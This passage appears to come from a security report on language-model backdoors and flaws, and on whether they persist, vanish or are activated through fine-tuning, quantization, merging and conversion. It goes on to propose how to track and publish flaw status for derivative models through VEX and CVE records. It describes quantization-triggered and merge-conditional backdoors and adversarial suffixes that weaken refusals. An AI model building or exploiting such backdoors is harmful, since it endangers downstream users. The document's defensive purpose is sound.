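Fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success rate, and reinforcement learning barely lowered it further. The attack succeeded 7% of the time on the fine-tuned 30-billion-weight model, which is easy to miss. Someone who knew the trigger and tried it ten times would have about a 48% chance of seeing no successful attack, and most users won't know the trigger.

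How well backdoors survive fine-tuning varies even more in smaller models. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, first on clean examples of the task that the backdoor targeted and then on programming and mathematics. On Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate of a simple backdoor fell from 87% to 2%. The rate for a backdoor that the attacker had written directly into the weights rose from 49% to 55%, and the rate for one designed to persist stayed at 100%.

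The data used in the second round of training also mattered. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the persistent backdoor fell to 67% when that round contained only new tasks, but stayed at 100% when it also included clean examples of the original task, which developers commonly add to stop a model from forgetting that task. Two fine-tunes of the same parent can therefore carry quite different risks.

Good results on ordinary tests aren't evidence that a backdoor is gone. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, almost the same as the 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean parent.

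Quantizing a model, which rounds its weights, doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) describes a model that is harmful both at full precision and after quantization. A cautious user should assume that NotesBot-7B-4bit has any backdoor found in NotesBot-7B until a test of that exact copy suggests otherwise.

**After merging.** Merging dilutes each parent's weights, which can disable a simple backdoor. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged a compromised version of Llama 3 8B with two clean fine-tunes by four common methods. An ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0% with all four, while a backdoor designed for merging kept a rate between 91.8% and 100%. If Pier-7B has a backdoor, its 30% share in Harbor-7B is therefore weak evidence of whether Harbor-7B has it too.

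An adapter may suppress a backdoor in the base model but doesn't delete it, so removing the adapter restores the original behaviour. An adapter can also have a flaw of its own. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour without modifying the base weights.

### Inputs that fool related models

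Small, deliberate changes to an input, called adversarial changes, can make even a model that nobody has tampered with give a wrong or harmful answer. Fine-tuned models often share such weaknesses with the model they came from.

*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) made more than 20,000 comparisons using image models fine-tuned from public base models. Attacks prepared with only the base model's weights were nearly as successful as those prepared with full access to the fine-tuned model. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) also found that fine-tuning does not erase sensitivities from the original training, but transfer depended strongly on which model was used to prepare the attack and which was targeted. An attack may therefore fail only because the attacker prepared it on a related model from which attacks transfer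 poorly to the target.

Both studies used image models, so their rates may not hold for NotesBot. Quantization also affects language models inconsistently. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites work in which quantized models became more resistant to attacks prepared on other models but more vulnerable to attacks aimed directly at them.

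A weakness can be largely confined to a model's quantized copy. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) searched for a piece of text that would make a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B comply with harmful requests while the 16-bit original refused. On 426 new requests, the text widened the compliance gap from 8.2 to 13.6 percentage points, mostly because the original refused more often, so the effect on the 4-bit copy itself was small.

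### Quantization that activates hidden behaviour

A derivative can also have a flaw that its parent lacks. A quantized copy can be harmful even when its parent passes every test, because rounding turns many different models into the same quantized model.

The toy version of NotesBot with three weights shows why. Its weights are 5.4, 2.1 and 7.7, and rounding them to the nearest half gives 5.5, 2.0 and 7.5. A model with the weights 5.6, 1.9 and 7.4 rounds to the same numbers. The two models may behave differently at full precision, but their quantized copies are identical. An attacker can therefore publish a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once it is quantized.

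Egashira, Staab and colleagues first demonstrated this attack on language models in 2024, using simple rounding methods. Their 2025 paper, *Mind the Gap*, extends it to GGUF. The attack worked on three models and nine GGUF variants, even though GGUF's more complicated rounding might have been expected to prevent it. Insecure code was up to 88.7 percentage points more common in the quantized copies than in the originals, and text that the attacker wanted to promote was up to 85.0 points more common.

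A dishonest publisher could upload a full-precision model, and a hobbyist could then make the GGUF copies that most people use. Neither the hobbyist nor the users would have a reason to suspect the original. A security researcher who tested only the original would correctly report that it is unaffected, but the copies would still have the flaw.

The result can depend on the exact rounding method. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, modified two translation models so that their quantized copies would confuse friend and foe, for example by translating "enemy" as "ally". At full precision, neither model made this mistake in the tests. The researchers then took versions designed to misbehave in an 8-bit format and ran them in other formats too:

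| Format | Terms reversed by NLLB-200-1.3B | By M2M100-1.2B |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (INT8) | 84.0% | 86.4% |
| 4-bit (NF4) | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| 4-bit (FP4 or INT4) | 5.1% | About 6.2% |

The label "4-bit" is too vague to establish whether a copy is affected. NF4 and FP4 both use four bits, yet the NLLB copy in one format reversed nine times as many terms as the copy in the other. Dardini and colleagues used computer-generated military messages, which may have made the attack easier than with real ones. The modified models also translated somewhat worse at full precision, so a strict quality check might have caught them.

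Merging can activate hidden behaviour in the same way. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of Qwen-3.5-9B whose backdoor never worked in tests before merging. After a merge with a programming model, it worked in 92–96% of attempts across a wide range of mixing proportions. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes models that are safe individually but lose their safety training when merged. Fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) showed that a concealed backdoor returned when the user fine-tuned the model.

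### Safety training that weakens by accident

Quantization can also unintentionally make a model less safe. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared quantized copies of six models with the originals, or with the most precise version available. The table counts copies that refused harmful requests at least 10 percentage points less often while their text quality stayed about the same. The formats from Q8_0 to Q2_K are GGUF variants with roughly 8 to 2 bits per weight, and the AWQ and GPTQ copies had 4 bits.

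| Format | Copies tested | Copies with many fewer refusals but similar quality |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 |

In the seven AWQ and GPTQ copies, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, even though its text scored better than the original's on a standard quality measure. Language models judged the answers, but a second judge agreed with the first on 89.9% of a large sample and confirmed the results for every copy in the last column. Kadadekar doesn't treat the zeros as a guarantee and rejected one of the Q4_K_M copies after further safety checks.

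Results for other models are less alarming. Agnihotri and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B complied with 14.7% of harmful requests at 16 bits, 11.0% as an AWQ copy and 19.0% in a simpler 4-bit format. With 300 requests per version, differences of this size could be chance. The rise in compliance with requests to deceive, from 42.7% to 53.7% in the simpler format, is harder to attribute to chance. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B seemed to become far more compliant at 4 bits, but the researchers classed 42% of its answers as incoherent because they were so repetitive, so some of the apparent compliance may be a failure to form a refusal rather than actual help with the request.

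Quantization may also undo a repair. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites an experiment in which quantization restored up to 83% of the sensitive information that developers had trained models to forget. If ExampleLab used such training to remove private data from Base-7B, a 4-bit copy of the fixed revision could still be affected, because it could start leaking the data again.

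Fine-tuning can weaken safety training even if the new data are harmless, according to research cited in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026). *Q-realign* (2026) found that the size of the effect depends on how risky the training data are, and that some models lost much more of their safety training than Llama 2 7B Chat did. The medical firm therefore can't rely on ExampleLab's safety tests, even though its clinical notes contain nothing malicious.

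### Flaws and derivation steps

The table gives the most reasonable starting assumption for each flaw. "Conversion" means moving a model to another file format without changing its weight values. Verdicts in cells without a source are based on where the flaw is located rather than on an experiment.

| Flaw | Fine-tuning | Quantization | Merging | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a pickle file | **Removed** when the developer saves a new file | **Removed** in GGUF, which *DITTO* classes as data-based | **Removed** when the developer saves a new file | **Removed** by safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found that the old file often remains |
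| Malicious configuration, template or tokenizer | **Inherited** with every copied file | **Inherited** with every copied file; Fogel and colleagues found templates inside GGUF files | **Must be tested**, since the files may come from either parent | **Inherited** with every copied file |
| Backdoor in the architecture | **Inherited**; 100% success in Ring and Divyanshu's test | **Must be tested**; depends on whether the tool keeps the added operations | **Must be tested**; depends on whose architecture the merge uses | **Inherited** in ONNX and TensorRT, as Ring and Divyanshu found; **removed** if only the weights move to clean code |
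| Backdoor in the weights | **Must be tested**; 7–74% success in Zhan and colleagues' models | **Must be tested**; 5–86% in Dardini and colleagues' models, depending on the format | **Must be tested**; 0% for an ordinary backdoor and 92–100% for a special one in Yuan and colleagues' merges | **Inherited**, because the weights are the same |
| Weakness to adversarial inputs | **Must be tested**; often inherited by image models in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* | **Must be tested**; Agnihotri and colleagues found differences between a model and its 4-bit copy | **Must be tested** | **Inherited**, because the weights are the same |
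| Harmful behaviour that the parent doesn't show | **Introduced** in some models, as in *Q-realign* | **Introduced** in 7 of Kadadekar's 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies | **Introduced** in 92–96% of attempts in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* | **Must be tested** only if the conversion also changes the template, tokenizer or code |

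## Carrying a record from a model to its derivatives

A record of a flaw in Base-7B helps a hospital that runs the derivative NotesBot-7B-4bit only if somebody works out whether the derivative has the flaw too and publishes the answer. Working this out requires knowing the model's lineage and something about the flaw. Many derivatives also have nobody willing to publish the answer.

### The procedure

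1. Find out which model, revision and part have the flaw. If the part is a file, get its hash. If it is the weights, get a test that reveals the flaw, such as a trigger and the answer it should produce.
2. List all the model's descendants, including the children of its children. Use `base_model` tags, bills of materials and searches for the file hash. Compare weights where an important model has no declared parent.
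3. Mark every descendant "unknown".
4. Start with the direct children and work down. For each model, ask what the fine-tuning, quantization, merge or conversion did to the flawed part. Compare hashes if the part is a file, and run the test on that exact revision if it is the weights.
5. Publish a status for each revision, with the date and the evidence. Leave it at "unknown" if there is no good evidence.
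6. Repeat the work when somebody corrects the record or uploads a new revision or derivative.

Derivatives start as "unknown" because a default of "affected" would raise a false alarm for every model that had lost the flaw, and a default of "unaffected" would reassure people whose models nobody had examined.

A search that stops at the first unaffected model on a branch can miss descendants that have the flaw. Even if the medical firm had replaced the tokenizer, the hobbyist could have taken the original directly from Base-7B. Quantization can also activate behaviour that the parent never showed.

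When the first person to notice a flaw finds it in a derivative, they should check that model's ancestors before its descendants. If the medical firm discovers the faulty tokenizer in NotesBot-7B and checks only NotesBot's descendants, nobody will look at Harbor-7B.

### Two flaws in the ExampleLab family

Suppose revision `27fa904c` of Base-7B has a faulty tokenizer and a separate hidden trigger in its weights. Testers compare tokenizer hashes and try the trigger 100 times on each set of weights they can download. The results in this example are invented.

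| Model and revision | Faulty tokenizer | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Base-7B, `27fa904c` | Affected; the record names it | Affected; worked 100 times |
| NotesBot-7B, `40be9d17` | Affected; same file hash | Affected; worked 9 times |
| NotesBot-7B-4bit, `8c1f05ae` | Affected; same file hash | Affected; worked 14 times |
| NotesBot-7B-4bit, `f2a6730d` | Unaffected; the hobbyist replaced the file | Affected; same weights as `8c1f05ae` |
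| Harbor-7B | Unaffected; its file matches Pier-7B's, which is sound | Unknown; never worked |
| base-latest | Affected while it pointed at `27fa904c` | Affected while it pointed at `27fa904c` |

The tokenizer column takes minutes to fill in. A matching hash proves that a model has the faulty file, but a model with a different hash may still have the fault, because somebody may have saved the same tokenizer with different spacing. Harbor is marked "unaffected" because its file matches one that testers know to be sound.

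Harbor's result for the trigger is harder to interpret. If the trigger worked in 3% of attempts, 100 attempts in a row would still all fail about 5% of the time, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. It is more careful to record "unknown" and publish the test result with it.

Only ExampleLab can supply the dates for the last row.

### What became of 16,977 flagged models

Nobody has run this procedure on a real family and published the results for every member. The closest evidence is an October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues, who searched GitHub for the names of the 16,977 models that Insights DB had flagged by January 2026. They could do this because Insights DB lists models by repository name. They also searched for derivatives and for applications in Spaces, Hugging Face's hosting service for demonstrations.

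| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Projects that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |
| Declared parents of other models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 children, 43 of them flagged |

A reference in code doesn't prove that anybody ran the model. The most frequently referenced model is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. Nguyen and colleagues therefore examined more closely how programs load 289 of the models. They found 553 places where a program loaded a model in a way that matched the conditions for the model's flaw, for example by opening a pickle file without the available protection. None of the recurring code patterns they identified included a check of the model's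 hash or origin.

Scanners flagged 43 of the 419 children, or about 10%, but this isn't the rate at which children inherit flaws. The researchers found the children through `base_model` tags, which most models on Hugging Face lack. Many of the 419 may never have been scanned. If only 100 had been, 43% of those scanned would have been flagged. Scanners may also have flagged some children for problems that their parents don't have. The sample is also lopsided, since four parents account for 206 of the 419 children.

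One of those four is lxyuan/distilbert-student, the sentiment model with the unsafe pickle file. Nguyen and colleagues found 594 references to it in 449 GitHub repositories, and it appears in 82 Spaces. Its 24 children have 11,925 downloads in total. Only four of the children have moved from the older format to safetensors. Scanners had not examined most of the 24, although several had warnings about what their pickle files import.

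Under the procedure, the four safetensors children would count as unaffected once someone had checked that no old pickle files remained in their repositories. The other 20 would stay "unknown" until someone inspected their files, because a new pickle file doesn't normally contain the parent's malicious code.

The study's figure of 57 also calls for caution, because the text and the summary table present it differently. In the text, it is the number of flagged models with a flagged parent, out of 3,765 that declare a parent (1.5%). In the table, it appears below a total of 530 parent models and seems to count flagged parents (10.8%). The first reading conflicts with the count of 43, because a flagged model with a flagged parent is a flagged child of a flagged model. The second is possible only if some children have several flagged parents, as merges can. The researchers may also have collected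 parents and children slightly inconsistently.

### Publishing the answer as a VEX statement

VEX gives the result of the procedure a form that programs can read. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) uses the same four statuses as SPDX: not affected, affected, fixed and under investigation. Each statement gives one status for one vulnerability, and the status must be correct for every product the statement covers. The medical firm's statement about the tokenizer could contain:

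```
author:           the medical firm
vul_id:           CVE-2026-0000
product_id:       pkg:huggingface/medfirm/NotesBot-7B@40be9d17
subcomponent_id:  tokenizer.json, SHA-256 05fa61ce
status:           affected
action_statement: Install the tokenizer from the corrected Base-7B
```

A complete statement also needs a version number, timestamps and a description of the vulnerability. CISA requires an action statement for every affected product, which is useful for derivatives because their remedy may differ from the base model's.

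VEX authors may identify products by hash or commit ID, so VEX works well for models without release numbers. They may also name a whole product family. ExampleLab could write that all derivatives of Base-7B are affected, but the statement would become wrong as soon as one derivative replaced the tokenizer.

VEX has no status for "unknown" in the sense of step 3. As in SPDX, "under investigation" doesn't cover models that nobody is testing, and CISA says not to assume any default status for a product without a statement. If there is no statement about Harbor-7B, it may be safe, dangerous or forgotten. A CVE record can at least list the model as unknown.

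An author who chooses "not affected" should give one of five standard justifications. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) explains them with examples from ordinary software, and most have a plausible counterpart in models.

| Justification | CISA's software example | Possible use for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Component not present | A product without Java can't have the flaw in Log4j, a Java library | Harbor-7B doesn't include Base-7B's tokenizer |
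| Vulnerable code not present | The compiler removed the faulty function | The developer saved a new pickle file without the malicious code |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | An old, unpatched program remains on disk but nothing runs it | The old pickle file is still there, but the application loads only safetensors |
| Adversary can't control the vulnerable code | A fixed setting keeps user input away from the faulty function | The application sends the model only fixed prompts, so nobody can insert the trigger |
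| Inline mitigations already exist | A built-in firewall blocks the attack | A hosting company's filter blocks every form of the trigger |

The last justification applies only if the protection stops every known attack and the user can't switch it off. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove a filter, so this justification will rarely suit a downloadable model. The third and fourth depend on the application, so they could support a statement about the hospital's system but not one about NotesBot-7B in general.

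None of the five justifications fits a backdoor that seems to have faded during fine-tuning or merging. The author can cite only a test in which the trigger failed, not a missing component or piece of code. CISA allows a written explanation instead, such as "The trigger failed in 100 attempts on this revision." This is more accurate than a justification that doesn't fit, but a program can't easily use it to decide whether to suppress an alert.

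### The Supplier ADP pilot

A hospital can't use a VEX statement it can't find, so the CVE Program has been testing a way to put these statements in the CVE record, where people already look. An Authorized Data Publisher (ADP) can add its own block of data, called a container, to a record that another organisation wrote. In the Supplier ADP pilot, suppliers use these containers to report whether their own products inherit a flaw from a component.

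The pilot began on 1 April 2026 with records in the official CVE List and was due to end on 31 July, according to the CVE Program's *Supplier ADP (SADP) Pilot*. The participants were Cisco, HeroDevs, Microsoft, Oracle, Red Hat and Siemens. A supplier can put its product data directly in the container or link to a VEX document hosted elsewhere (CVE Program, *CVE Announce*, 2026). The CVE Board had noted that the record format had no fields for inheritance between products, so the participants had to use experimental ones.

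The idea suits derivatives. If ExampleLab's record named only Base-7B and the medical firm were a supplier in the scheme, the firm could add NotesBot-7B to the record as affected. A scanner that read the containers would then find NotesBot by NotesBot's own package URL, without having to trace the model back to Base-7B.

The scheme's definitions come from software, though. The products in a supplier's container must "use or depend on" those in the original record. An application that loads Base-7B clearly does. NotesBot-7B runs without Base-7B, so the firm would have to argue that training from Base-7B's weights counts as use. If the CVE Program wants suppliers to report on fine-tunes, it should say so.

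By 12 May, RogoLabs' *SADP Tracker* had counted 793 records with supplier data, all from Siemens. Siemens had pushed for the scheme, according to its page of security notices, *Missing Authentication Vulnerability in Node-RED on SIMATIC IoT2050 with Industrial OS*. One large supplier can therefore add data in volume within six weeks. It is unclear from the count whether any scanner used the data, and the CVE Program listed that as an open question. The Program planned a formal review for August to decide whether and how to continue.

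Participants at the CVE Program's October 2025 workshop worried about an "explosion of data" and about competing claims in one record. Popular models could raise both problems, since a base model with 175 derivatives could attract 175 additions. The CVE Board also wanted coordination so that suppliers' additions wouldn't surprise the original project. The CVE Program expects some legitimate disagreement between suppliers and CNAs, because a flaw can be harmless in one product and serious in another. If they disagree about whether the flaw is a vulnerability at all, they have to use the program's dispute process.

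The pilot's greatest limitation for models is that it accepts only suppliers that are also CNAs. The CVE Program had 502 CNAs of all kinds at the end of March 2026. The medical firm could apply to become one, but the hobbyist and the anonymous account behind Harbor-7B almost certainly won't.

### Derivatives that nobody maintains

CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) lets authors choose whether to issue VEX statements. CISA expects most suppliers to decide for commercial reasons, and independent open-source developers perhaps for personal ones. The hobbyist may have made the 4-bit copy in one evening and never looked at it again, and whoever runs the account behind Harbor may not answer messages.

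Ordinary software has this problem too. At a CVE Program forum in July 2026, Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools were finding flaws in abandoned projects that no CNA was clearly responsible for, and that overloaded suppliers could struggle to confirm reports in time. He was discussing who should assign identifiers, but an abandoned derivative also needs someone to test it.

VEX allows third parties to write statements, so someone else can write one if the publisher doesn't respond. ExampleLab understands the flaw best and has a test for it, but may not know about every derivative or want to judge other people's models. The hospital can test the exact copy it runs and has the strongest reason to do so. But if it keeps the result to itself, every other user has to repeat the work. A security company could test popular derivatives but has little reason to spend time on obscure ones.

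When the flaw is in a file, the site that hosts the models is in the best position to find the affected derivatives. Hugging Face has the files of every public derivative on its site, along with the declared parents, and could compare tokenizer hashes across all of them at once. It already displays warnings from scanners made by Protect AI and JFrog. Protect AI's scanner had covered 1.4 million repositories by April 2025.

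The scanners behind these warnings look for unsafe files and hidden operations, but not for poisoned training data, so they would probably miss a trigger in the weights of Base-7B. A warning also doesn't carry over from the scanned repository to models derived from it. Developers may never see the warning if their program downloads the model by name, because it appears on the model's web page. Nguyen and colleagues propose that download functions warn users or ask for approval. They also want machine-readable vulnerability records for models, so that hosting sites can pass warnings on to derivatives.

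A hosting site could start by putting a notice on every declared descendant: "A parent of this model has a known flaw. Nobody has checked this model yet." This would carry out step 3 without the publishers' help, but it would also put notices on many unaffected models. Ultralytics/YOLO11, one of the flagged models in the study, has 100 direct children. If the flaw is in a file, the site could avoid most unnecessary notices by comparing file hashes first.

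Hidden triggers are harder to handle because third parties need the trigger to test a derivative, but if ExampleLab publishes it, attackers can use it against every derivative that still responds to it. ExampleLab could first share the trigger privately with hosting sites and known developers, and publish it later. Until then, users would have to rely on test results they couldn't check.

If nobody tests an abandoned model, its users can often replace it. Once the medical firm releases a corrected NotesBot-7B, the hospital can make its own 4-bit copy instead of waiting for the hobbyist. An abandoned fine-tune is harder to replace, because the hospital would need the data used to train it.

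### One record or many

There are three ways to organise the results. The CNA could list every derivative in one record, CNAs could publish a separate record for each derivative, or one record could cover the base model while other parties publish VEX statements about its derivatives.

Suppose Base-7B has 175 derivatives, the average that Ajibode and colleagues found, and 60 of them have the flaw. Lineage data reveal only 50 of the 175, including 17 with the flaw. The makers of ten of these 50 test their models and find the flaw in four.

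| Approach | Correct alerts | False matches | Missed matches | Marked for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record that lists all 50 as affected | 17 | 33 | 43 | 0 |
| A separate record for each model confirmed as affected | 4 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| One record plus VEX statements, with "unknown" for known descendants that lack one | 4 | 0 | 43 | 40, of which 13 have the flaw |

The last row gives users the most accurate information, but it depends on a scanner that reads a model's parents from its bill of materials and searches for records about those parents. Without such a scanner, the 40 untested models would produce no alert, and missed matches would rise to 56. None of the approaches finds the 43 affected models whose lineage nobody knows.

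A single record could produce the same result as the last row if the CNA listed the tested models correctly and marked the other 40 as "unknown". It would work better with existing tools, because users could find everything in one place. But if each of the 50 known derivatives gets a new revision every month, ExampleLab has to examine and enter 600 revisions a year, most of them of models it didn't make. With VEX, each active developer handles 12 and already knows what changed, although somebody still has to collect the developers' statements and deal with contradictions.

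Separate records take the most work per model, since each needs its own identifier, description and CNA. They also conflict with the rule that products that share code should share an identifier, at least when the flaw is in a copied file. Because someone has to request each record, neglected derivatives will rarely get one.

One record plus VEX statements is therefore the best general arrangement, as long as the CNA also lists the most widely used derivatives in the record, marking their status "unknown" if necessary. Users of those models would then get some warning even if their scanner ignores VEX and lineage. A derivative should have its own record when the flaw first appears in it. If Base-7B and NotesBot-7B are sound but quantization activates harmful behaviour in NotesBot-7B-4bit, the record should name the 4-bit copy, and the search for affected descendants should start there.
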